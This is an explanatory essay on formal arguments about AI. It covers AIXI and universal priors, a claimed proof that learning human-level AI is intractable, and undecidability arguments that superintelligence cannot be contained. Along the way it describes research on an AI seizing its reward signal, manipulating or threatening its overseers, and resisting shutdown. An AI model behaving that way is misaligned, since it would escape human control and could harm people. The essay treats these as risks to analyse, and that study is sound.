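Many AI researchers think intelligence is a large collection of methods and knowledge that nobody could condense into a few formulas. Hutter disagreed "from a theoretical point of view", because AIXI is simple and "seems to serve all needs". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called AIXI a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". If general intelligence has such a simple form, one might expect someone to find a simple program for it, perhaps suddenly.

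*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful argument. It places human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on a single scale based on the Legg–Hutter measure, with AIXI at the top. It suggests that training a large network to predict internet text is a limited approximation of universal prediction, and that adding planning would bring the network closer to AIXI. So developers might be able to reach superintelligence by extending today's methods, without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. The paper calls these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

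Researchers also use ideal agents to look for dangers. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. For example, a cleaning robot's supervisor might press a reward button whenever the office is clean. Everything the robot has seen would then fit two explanations, that it is rewarded for the clean office or that it is rewarded for the button press. It could test them by pressing the button itself while the office is dirty, and if the reward arrives, the button explanation remains possible. According to Cohen and colleagues, "no observation can refute" the idea that the reward itself was the goal, so the agent has an incentive to take control of it. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely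 be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

### The cost of trying every program

No computer can run AIXI, or even Solomonoff's predictor. If the predictor were computable, another program could run it and always output the opposite of its prediction. The predictor would then be wrong at every step, but it can make only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program generates. A computer can approximate the predictor by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is.

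Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Each program must also output an estimate of its future reward. Before its first action, AIXItl searches all proofs up to some length for proofs that particular programs never overestimate this reward. Then, each time it acts, it runs all the programs with such proofs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate.

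This takes time of order *t* × 2ˡ per action. For programs of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. If every atom in the visible universe could run a billion billion of these programs a second, choosing one action would take more than 10¹⁹⁵ years. The initial search takes even longer, because the proofs are usually much longer than the programs. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ candidate proofs of up to 10,000 bits.

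AIXItl is also guaranteed only to do at least as well as any program within its limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. Hutter says that if some program outperforms people, AIXItl will too, apart from the enormous slowdown, but an argument for superintelligence has to establish that such a program exists. Leike and Hutter have also proved that ordinary computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, but the agent in their proof stores AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps in a table, and later rewards count for little. Like the table of every possible conversation, this table exists only in the mathematical sense.

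Hutter's example of code-breaking shows how far AIXI's abilities are from those of real machines. A message encrypted with RSA depends on a public number that is the product of two large primes. AIXI needs very little information to learn to decrypt such messages, since a short program can find the primes by trying every divisor. This would take longer than the age of the universe, but AIXI has no limit on computing time. Hutter calls the separation of data from computing time one of the key insights behind the theory, but it also means that AIXI can't show that a machine could do any of this in practice.

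The same gap undermines the argument from simplicity. A short program can also define perfect chess, by trying every continuation to the end of the game, but nobody can run it to completion. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. Hutter agreed that practical systems would need special-purpose methods, probably many of them. He also raised the possibility that evolution has stored information in our genes that nobody could derive from a simple formula in a reasonable time. So intelligence could have a simple definition and still require a very complicated program in practice.

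### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. For prediction, this matters little in the long run, because any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter. If the interpreter is 10,000 bits long, changing machines adds at most 10,000 to the limit on mistakes. That many extra mistakes could ruin the predictions for a short sequence, but would make almost no difference to a very long one.

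AIXI has no such protection, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any fixed behavior that a program can follow, such as always pulling the left lever, they construct a universal machine on which a particular environment has a very short program. This environment is normal while the agent pulls the left lever, but if the agent ever does anything else, it never gets any reward again. They call this "hell". An AIXI based on this machine starts out almost certain that doing anything else leads to hell. As long as it keeps pulling the left lever, everything it sees fits that belief exactly as well as it fits an ordinary world, so it never becomes less certain.

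Suppose the prior assigns hell a probability of 99%. Since rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, disobeying can't be worth more than about 0.01 on average, even if an ordinary world would give the maximum reward. If pulling the left lever is worth more than that, AIXI keeps pulling it. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the same kind of prior could keep AIXI using a method that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin would do on average.

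With these numbers, the bad machine can run any of the good machine's programs with only seven or eight extra bits, so the limit on the Solomonoff predictor's mistakes would rise by seven or eight. That predictor observes the next bit whatever it predicts, so it can correct its mistakes, but AIXI never observes the reward the right lever would have given.

The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness, because its scores depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. If the measure uses a normal machine and AIXI uses a bad one, AIXI can score almost as low as any agent could. If the measure uses a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

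They consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Forcing the agent to explore more would help it escape a bad starting belief, but one agent designed this way has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Ebtekar and colleagues reduce the problem for prediction by giving the predictor access to all the programming languages and other information its designers have. Their theorem doesn't cover an agent whose beliefs stop it from taking the actions that would correct them.

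### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Real neural networks may share some of Solomonoff induction's bias toward simplicity. In 2024 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that one kind of model can learn many different tasks, despite the no-free-lunch theorem, because real data tends to have simple structure and neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In their experiments, even language models with random weights were more likely to generate simple sequences than complicated ones.

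Ebtekar and colleagues discuss further evidence, which they describe as preliminary. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that when a network has many more units than it needs, a disproportionate share of its possible weights compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Picking weights at random until the network fits the training data would therefore probably produce one of these simpler functions. But narrow networks are only loosely related to short programs, and developers don't train networks by picking weights at random. Nobody yet knows whether the bias toward simpler functions extends to short programs in general, or how ordinary training affects it.

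Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of random programs, so that it learned to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, the training data can't fully explain why such networks do well on new inputs, so the network or the training method must have had a suitable bias from the start.

These results help explain how a general-purpose learner can succeed at many kinds of real problems. They don't give such a learner AIXI's guarantees, and they concern prediction much more than planning. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models still have trouble with robust planning, very long tasks and continual learning.

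### Which risk arguments need AIXI?

The argument that somebody might suddenly discover a simple recipe for superintelligence depends on there being a fast version of AIXI, or of something equally general and simple. Without one, a forecast of sudden progress has to rely on other evidence, such as how quickly AI systems are improving or how much they speed up research.

AIXI is a poor guide to how an AI would treat threats to its own existence. It considers only computable environments, and since it isn't computable itself, none of them can contain it. So it can't represent itself as a program on a computer that somebody might switch off. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment. But the usual argument that an AI would resist being switched off is much simpler. An agent that plans to achieve almost any goal can predict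 that it will probably fail if it stops running. This argument assumes a competent planner with some knowledge of its own situation, but it doesn't need a universal prior.

The argument about seizing rewards doesn't need unlimited computing either. The cleaning robot's two explanations fit the same data however fast the robot thinks. The argument requires an agent that plans to get reward, considers that the reward signal itself might be what counts, and is capable enough to take control of that signal. Cohen and colleagues say they rely on "a few assumptions". Hutter had already written in 2003 that an AI might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward, and that this "has nothing specifically to do with AIXI", because any intelligence superior to ours could do it.

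The ideal agent does help answer one question, which is whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out from the evidence what its designers wanted. If even an agent with unlimited computing power can't rule out the wrong explanation, greater intelligence alone won't be enough.

The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, so the agent's behaviour depends on its initial bias. With one of Leike and Hutter's bad universal Turing machines, AIXI would never touch its reward button because it would expect to lose all future reward if it did. A real system's bias comes from its design and training. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust a network's weights, and the resulting network might plan to get reward, pursue what its designers intended, or do something else. Researchers have to study trained networks to find out which.

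## The claimed proof that learning human-level AI is intractable

AIXI could learn almost anything that a program can generate, but only with impossible amounts of computing. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that machine learning faces a similar obstacle whenever it aims at human-level AI. They accept that the mind may be a computation, so that a suitable program exists, but they argue that nobody can find it by learning from data in a feasible time. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "Flying pigs are also possible in principle", and criticise AI researchers for treating what is possible in theory as achievable in practice.

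### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from an error-free, unbiased record of what people do in different situations, and can use any existing or future learning method. The goal is a program that behaves roughly as people do.

In the formal version, which they call AI-by-Learning, a situation is a string of *n* bits and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ counts as human-like in situation *s*. Ingenia receives a source of examples and a limit *K* on the length of the program, and has to find a program *A* within that limit such that

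Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which *A* has to exceed that probability. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial in *n*.

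This is a very low standard. Suppose *n* is 100, the margin is 1/*n*², and there are only two possible behaviours, one of them human-like. Then *A* has to be right just 50.01% of the time, and Ingenia's method needs to succeed in only one attempt in 10,000. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if even this is infeasible, building a human-like AI from messy real-world data must be harder still.

### From Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning

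The proof is a reduction from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to decide whether a source of examples with yes-or-no answers is "perfect" or "chance", given a limit on program length and a promise that the source is one of the two. For a perfect source, some fast program within the limit always gives the right answer. For a chance source, no program within the limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin, however long it runs.

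Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. This settled a question that had been open for three decades. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

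Suppose that some fast method, M, solves AI-by-Learning. We can give M the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance source, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours, and then test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Say M succeeds in one run out of 100, and a successful run produces a program that is right 51% of the time. If we run M 500 times on a perfect source, the probability of at least one success is over 99%, and a test on a million fresh examples easily distinguishes 51% from 50%. On a chance source, no program that M produces can pass the test. M would therefore give us a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so if no such way exists, M cannot exist either.

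Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that claims that AGI is inevitable are therefore false. They call existing systems "decoys" that look human-like only in careless tests and are wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also extend it to plans for building a mind piece by piece, since anyone who could feasibly make the pieces and join them could feasibly make the whole. In articles from 2025 and 2026, members of the group treat the theorem as settled. They add that the sun will burn out before machine learning produces AGI, and that nobody can automate cognitive science.

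### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

The reduction is fine as a piece of mathematics, but it isn't about people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the letter D stands for two different things in the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the source of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any source that an efficient process could generate. (The critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.)

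The reduction works only with the second meaning. Suppose M learns human behaviour very well and nothing else. If we give M examples from a perfect source that have nothing to do with people, it may well fail to learn them, and we would wrongly conclude that they came from a chance source. M wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so it could exist without contradiction. The proof rules out only a method that can learn from every efficiently generated source, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some quick-to-compute functions are probably unlearnable.

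Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and it would show equally well that no network can learn those labels. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to classify the photographs well. The proof would also show that nobody can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, where an image is dark if its average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. That task is trivial, because a learner who knows that the rule is a whole-number threshold on average brightness has only 256 candidates to consider. By the sample complexity formula, about 86 examples are enough for 90% accuracy in 95% of attempts.

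A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in a particular case. Guerzhoy illustrates this with SAT, a puzzle in which each statement in a list must be marked true or false so that a set of conditions is met. SAT is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method for puzzles in which every condition involves only two statements. Showing that something is a SAT puzzle therefore doesn't show that it is hard. Human behaviour is also a particular case, and it is highly structured. For instance, almost all the moves in a record of human chess games are legal.

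Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's problem easier than a real engineer's by providing better data and setting a lower standard, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that can cope with any source. Their result therefore isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, although they say it is.

The low standard is evidence against applying the theorem to people. Suppose a situation is the beginning of an English sentence, and the next word counts as human-like if a person might well write it there. A program that always answers "the" does much better than one that picks words at random from a dictionary, however long the beginnings are, so it meets the formal standard. So does any program that always gives the most common answer, provided that some answers are noticeably more common than others. Yet van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems "fail to meet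 the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". This can't be right for human language, because a program that always answers "the" meets that standard.

The theorem also depends heavily on the limit on program length. In Hirahara's version, every perfect source follows a simple rule that checks whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. For inputs of 1,000 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, so about 7,000 examples are enough to learn one to 90% accuracy. A learner can find a rule that fits by solving simultaneous equations, which Hirahara notes is easy. It is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would do the same job. But a list of the positions takes only about 1,000 bits, so the difficulty disappears once the learner can write programs slightly longer than its inputs.

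Real models are far beyond that point. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) says the leading ones have about a trillion parameters and accept inputs of up to about a million tokens, or about 30 million bits. These models presumably still couldn't learn some other sources, such as pseudorandom functions. So the general claim that some sources are too hard to learn still stands, but it rests on cryptographic assumptions instead of Hirahara's theorem, and it still isn't a claim about people.

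### People who execute arbitrary algorithms

One might try to repair the proof by appealing to universality. A person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including one whose results nobody can feasibly learn to predict. If people sometimes do this, then parts of the record of human behaviour are unlearnable, and perhaps the theorem applies to it after all.

Guerzhoy finds several problems with this repair. It is not obvious that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is limited. They usually have to write down the intermediate steps, and if the record includes those steps, learning may become much easier. If the record leaves them out, the task may become unnatural. For example, nobody can predict what a person will write when encrypting a message with a secret list of random numbers, but this is hardly an interesting limit on AI. People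 may also execute only algorithms that are already well known, or close to ones that are. In that case the training data could include code for them, and a learner could use that code instead of working out the algorithm from its results.

Even if some of the record is unlearnable, it may not matter much, because the formal standard is an average over all situations and people rarely encrypt messages by hand. A program that failed every time they did, but only then, would pass easily. It would also be at human level, because other people can't predict the encrypted messages either.

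A model could even be convincingly human-like in those situations. Fortnow proves that when a model of a certain general kind learns as well as it can from the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, it treats that output as almost perfectly random. Such a model can't reproduce the generator's output, but it can produce strings that no efficient test can tell apart from it. This counts as success if "human-like" means doing something nobody could distinguish from what a person would do, but not if it means doing exactly what a person would do.

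Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. The closest is a post on X, cited by Guerzhoy, in which van Rooij suggests it is significant that the proof covers only sources an efficient process could generate, not all sources. This point has some merit, since a brain is presumably an efficient process, and restricting the theorem about arbitrary sources makes it stronger. But the restriction is much too loose, because efficient processes can also generate strings that no person would produce and the outputs of cryptographic functions designed to be impossible to reverse.

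Some of their arguments don't depend on the theorem. They are right that even if the mind is a computation, it doesn't follow that somebody will soon build one, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. They also cite studies in which apparently human-like systems did much worse on stricter tests. Those studies are the right kind of evidence about the systems they tested, though newer systems need new tests. But they go on to say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, which would mean that no test result could ever count against their view.

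### Evolution and childhood

In the 2026 classification of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P does not equal NP, then either P equals NP, which few experts believe, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the experts' view of P and NP than to believe in such a coincidence. It is easier still to doubt that the task was intractable.

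The argument from evolution has some weaknesses. Intractability is about how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, and evolution is a single case, so its success doesn't show how fast the difficulty grows. Guerzhoy also mentions a possible selection effect. We could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, even if such planets were extraordinarily rare. Still, anyone who relies on this has to accept that human intelligence was an extremely unlikely accident, which is a lot to assume in defense of a theorem that doesn't apply to people anyway.

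Evolution is also weak evidence about learning from data alone. It produced human minds through billions of years of natural selection among organisms in a physical world, not by searching for a program that matched a record of human behaviour. Its success counts against the claim that no feasible process could produce a human-level mind, but only weakly against the narrower claim that training on recorded behaviour can't produce one.

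Children are closer to Ingenia's situation. A child learns to talk and behave like other people within a few years, from far less language than a large language model receives. Van Rooij and colleagues intend their theorem to cover every possible method of learning human behaviour, which would include whatever method children use. Children presumably succeed because evolution gave them a suitable inductive bias and because they can act, ask questions and see what happens. A machine might succeed for the same reasons. Guerzhoy allows that we may never discover a good enough bias, but nobody has proved that we can't.

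Van Rooij and colleagues have a sensible rule for psychology. If a theory implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem, researchers should try to revise the theory until the problem becomes tractable, while keeping its motivating ideas. (In 2020 some of the same group argued that intractability is a problem for evolutionary explanations too.) The rule works just as well for AI-by-Learning. If the formal problem is intractable and children do something very similar every day, the formal problem is probably a poor description of what children do.

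### Arguments that turn out to be about learning

Guerzhoy classifies sceptical arguments by whether they concern computability, speed, learning, representation, or the claim that language is not a computation at all. Guerzhoy calls the Ingenia theorem a paradigm case of the arguments about learning, since it allows for a suitable program that exists and runs quickly.

Many other arguments are also about what training can produce. Yann LeCun has argued that human-level language requires a model of the world and that language models lack one. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on cause and effect, has made a similar argument about reasoning through the effects of an intervention. A large enough network could probably contain such a model, so both arguments depend on whether training on text would produce one.

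Some arguments belong in other categories. The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, compares language models to n-gram models, which are too limited to produce human-level language. Guerzhoy therefore classifies it as an argument about representation, and its strength depends on how accurate the comparison is. Fodor argued that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", which is roughly the problem of working out which facts a change affects. The general problem is intractable, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy classifies this as an argument that human-level language *may* be intractable.

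Whether a claim is about computability or learning determines what could settle it. If a task were uncomputable, no improvement in hardware or data would help. Whether a model can learn something depends on the data, the training method and the model's inductive bias, and developers keep changing all three. So a sceptic who makes a claim about learning usually needs experiments, and has to repeat them as the models change. Guerzhoy credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument precisely enough for others to find the mistake, which is impossible with most informal arguments.

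### What a valid proof would have to show

A proof that machines can't learn human behaviour would have to use some fact about human behaviour. Guerzhoy says such a proof would need a mathematical description of the data and a precise definition of "human-like". It would then have to show how to turn any instance of a known hard problem into a task of learning from data that people could actually produce. Nobody has come close to doing this, mainly because nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour.

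As with the proof that language models must hallucinate, a theorem of this kind also cannot rule out success on a single source of data. If a suitable program exists, so does a "learning method" that ignores the examples and outputs that program. A valid proof would have to cover a large family of sources, such as every language or culture that humans could have developed, and show that the family is varied enough to include problems that are hard even for a learner whose inductive bias suits humans in general.

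The hard cases would also have to matter for human-level AI. A proof that machines can't predict secret codes wouldn't rule out an AI that can do a person's job. And since Ingenia's program has to imitate people, even a valid proof might not cover a system that learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo partly did, and became as capable as people without behaving much like them.

Guerzhoy hasn't proved that human behaviour is learnable, and doesn't claim to have. Such a proof would also require a mathematical description of human behaviour, or a machine that had learned it. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, the demonstration will probably come before a proof that such a system is possible.

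## The proof that no test can recognise every safe AI

The Ingenia theorem covers every efficiently generated source of data, so it doesn't settle what machines can learn about people. Arguments that nobody can ever verify an advanced AI's safety have a similar gap. They take a theorem about all programs, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and apply it to one program that somebody might build.

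### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, such as never outputting a 7. According to the theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, the property is undecidable, which means that no single test gives the right answer for every program. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as being under 1,000 characters long, which a computer can check easily.

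The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose a perfect test could determine whether any given program will ever cause harm. To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a new program, Q, which runs P without letting it affect anything else and then does something harmful. Q causes harm exactly when P stops, so applying the test to Q would reveal whether P stops. No test can do that for every P, so the perfect test for harm can't exist.

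Much the same proof works for any other property the theorem covers. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can ask about the opposite property instead.) Now let Q run P and then behave like some program that has the property. Q has the property exactly when P stops.

### Applying it to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this proof to argue that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence is safe. They define a superintelligent machine as one that takes the state of the world as input, acts on the world according to its output, and can run any program that a universal Turing machine can. Guaranteeing that it will never do harm would then seem to require predicting what every possible program does. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, announced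 in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown that "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI".

The paper itself is a little more cautious. It concedes that approximate methods exist for undecidable problems, so in the best case people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* doesn't include this concession.

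The weak step in the argument is the inference from "can run any program" to "nobody can verify it". A program that runs whatever program a user gives it and converts all the output to lower case is universal, and no method can always predict what it will print, or whether it will print anything. But it will never print a capital letter, as anyone can confirm by reading its last few lines. A universal machine can therefore have properties that are easy to prove, and whether harmlessness is among them depends on the machine.

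The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge makes a related objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). An AI could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they do.

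Manuel Alfonseca accepts the comparison with people. Yuan (2021), in a news report on the paper, quotes him as asking, "Is it possible to control a human being in all circumstances?" It isn't, and nobody has a perfect test for dangerous people either, but societies mostly manage without one. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the same is true of the software on people's phones. They doubt that societies could manage a superintelligence without such a test. That worry is reasonable, since a superintelligence could do far more damage than a person or a phone, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle it.

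### The case against building

Researchers have published many similar results. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) cites work on whether anyone can control an AI, monitor it, or determine if it complies with ethical rules. It also cites Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy's 2023 survey of impossibility results. The survey concludes that results like Rice's rule out 100% guarantees of security, but that some of the theorems are too specific to apply widely or depend on unstated assumptions.

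Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, goes further in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on several fields to argue that people can't fully control advanced AI. When he published a book on the subject in 2024, he said that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. He argues that building a superintelligence is reckless if nobody can verify that it's safe and a single mistake could kill everyone.

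*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) starts from similar theorems but recommends a quite different policy. It argues that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable" and proposes a varied population of competing AI agents so that none can dominate. If undecidability can support both policies, the arguments for them must depend mostly on other premises.

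Yampolskiy's policy depends on the premise that nobody can verify the *particular* system somebody wants to build. Rice's theorem doesn't imply this. The premise may still be true of every system that developers know how to build today, and that would be a good reason for caution. But the reason would be that nobody has a proof of safety yet, which could change as engineering advances.

### Three short programs

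Suppose the command `harm()` does something that everyone agrees is harmful, and consider these three programs:

| Program | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prints "I am not dangerous" and stops | Harmless |
| B | Counts to ten, then runs `harm()` | Harmful |
| C | Searches through all possible proofs from the standard axioms of set theory, and runs `harm()` if it finds a proof that 0 = 1 | Unknown |

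Program A is CSER's example. Program C does harm only if the axioms contradict each other. Almost all mathematicians believe that they don't, so C is very probably harmless. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, these axioms can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so they can't prove that C is harmless. A mathematician could prove that C is harmless from stronger axioms, but would have to trust those axioms.

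A simple test gives all three verdicts. If a program doesn't contain the command `harm()` and can't create new code, the test returns "harmless". Otherwise it runs the program for up to a million steps in a simulation where `harm()` has no effect. It returns "harmful" if the program reaches `harm()`, "harmless" if the program stops without reaching it, and "unknown" if the program is still running after a million steps. This test never gives a wrong verdict, so a test that may return "unknown" can avoid the "positive error rate" that Alfonseca and colleagues thought unavoidable.

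A better test would answer "unknown" less often. For instance, it could recognise that a program will never reach a `harm()` command placed after an endless loop. But any test that makes no mistakes must still answer "unknown" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a list of the right answers for them would produce the perfect test that Rice's theorem rules out.

People don't have to run the unknown programs, though. Anyone who runs only programs with a "harmless" verdict will lose some useful ones and never run a harmful one. The Linux operating system already applies this policy to small programs called eBPF programs, which users can ask to run inside its core. A verifier rejects any program that it can't show to be safe, including some that are. (The verifier has had bugs, but Rice's theorem didn't cause them.)

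A verdict of "unknown" can also change. Somebody could write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and runs `harm()` if it finds one. Nobody had proved that program harmless until November 2026, but the proof of the hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude now shows that it is.

Alfonseca and colleagues also give an example that has since been partly solved. A "busy beaver" is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and leaves the most marks before stopping of any machine with the same number of states. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. They noted that about 40 machines with only five states seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it, and inferred that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof.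 The five-state busy beaver is a machine found in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. The general problem is still undecidable, and larger machines are much harder, but the proof shows that undecidability doesn't rule out solving a particular case.

CSER observes that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, as program C's is, takes deliberate effort. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because developers train neural networks instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and the results can be extremely hard to predict in practice without being undecidable. CSER also calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

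### Cost and the definition of harm

Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss the idea of restricting AI to programs that people can verify. They argue that a superintelligence would need a universal programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and that existing verification methods can't handle these.

People can prove that a program meets its specification even when it is written in a universal language. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The team wrote seL4 in C, a universal language that most operating systems use. The effort required is a more serious obstacle than the language, since the proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

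Neural networks are decidable in principle. A network with fixed weights does a fixed amount of computation in each pass, so if the surrounding software limits the number of passes, the system always stops. Melo and colleagues point out that if its input is at most *L* bits long, one could try all 2ᴸ possible inputs. That takes about a million trials for 20 bits, but about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 bits.

Some methods are better than trying every input. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of 300-unit networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They also showed that checking such networks is NP-hard in general, so no method is likely to be fast in the worst case. Today's language models have billions of weights or more, and nobody knows how to prove much of interest about them. Future networks might be easier to check if developers designed them for it.

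Engineers could also state exactly what they wanted to prove about the aircraft networks. For example, the network must never report that all is clear when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm for a chatbot. The same information about drug doses could help a nurse and endanger somebody else, and people may still dispute decades later whether an economic policy does more harm than good.

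The undecidability proofs assume that this problem is already solved. Alfonseca and colleagues treat "harmful" as a property that every program either has or lacks. Melo and colleagues assume a "judge", a program that labels each output acceptable or unacceptable. They note that developers with such a judge could run it on every output and replace any it rejected. The system would then produce only outputs that the judge accepted, and nobody would have to verify the network. So a perfect definition of harm that a computer could apply quickly would remove much of the safety problem, despite Rice's theorem.

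### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues agree that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from building a provably safe AI. They recommend starting with components that have been proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. This can produce infinitely many safe systems, but finding those combinations may be difficult because components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as some medicines are.

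Melo and colleagues mainly propose that every AI should come with a guarantee that it will halt. The software that runs a language model usually provides this already by cutting off the answer after a set number of tokens. But an agent may run the model in an open-ended loop, which removes the guarantee. They suggest restoring it with a counter that limits the total number of steps, or with a penalty that grows over time.

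The paper argues that guaranteed halting makes safety decidable. This is true of the counter, because a program that can take only a trillion steps can read only a limited amount of input, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. It isn't true of every program that always halts. Consider a program that receives a number *n*, runs some other program P for *n* steps, and then does something harmful if P has stopped by then. This program halts for every *n*, but it is harmful for some *n* exactly when P eventually stops, so a perfect safety test for such programs would again solve the halting problem.

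The penalty has a different weakness. Melo and colleagues give the formula

*U* = *R* − *αe*^(*βt*)

where *U* is the value that the AI is supposed to maximise, *R* is its reward, *t* is the time it has been running, and *α* and *β* set the size and growth of the penalty. If *R* can't exceed 100, *α* is 1, and *β* is 0.1 per hour, the penalty outweighs any possible reward after about 46 hours. An AI that really maximises *U* then has a strong reason to stop. But whether a trained AI pursues the goal its designers specified is one of the things that Melo and colleagues want to be able to verify, so they can't rely on it to guarantee halting.

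Requiring an AI to halt would help with accidents caused by a failure to stop. Melo and colleagues mention the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house because he doesn't know how to stop it. But most fears about AI concern what it might do before it stops. Program B counts to ten, does its harm and halts, so it meets the requirement. If an agent deletes a hospital's records in its first minute, shutting down an hour later doesn't restore them. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't guarantee alignment, and that verifying a system that halts may still be intractable.

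### Certifying intelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also concluded from Rice's theorem that people might not even know when superintelligent machines had arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is also a property of programs. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls this mistaken. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs alone, and intelligence plausibly depends on speed too. Fox imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. Its answers might be just as good, but people would hardly consider it equally intelligent.

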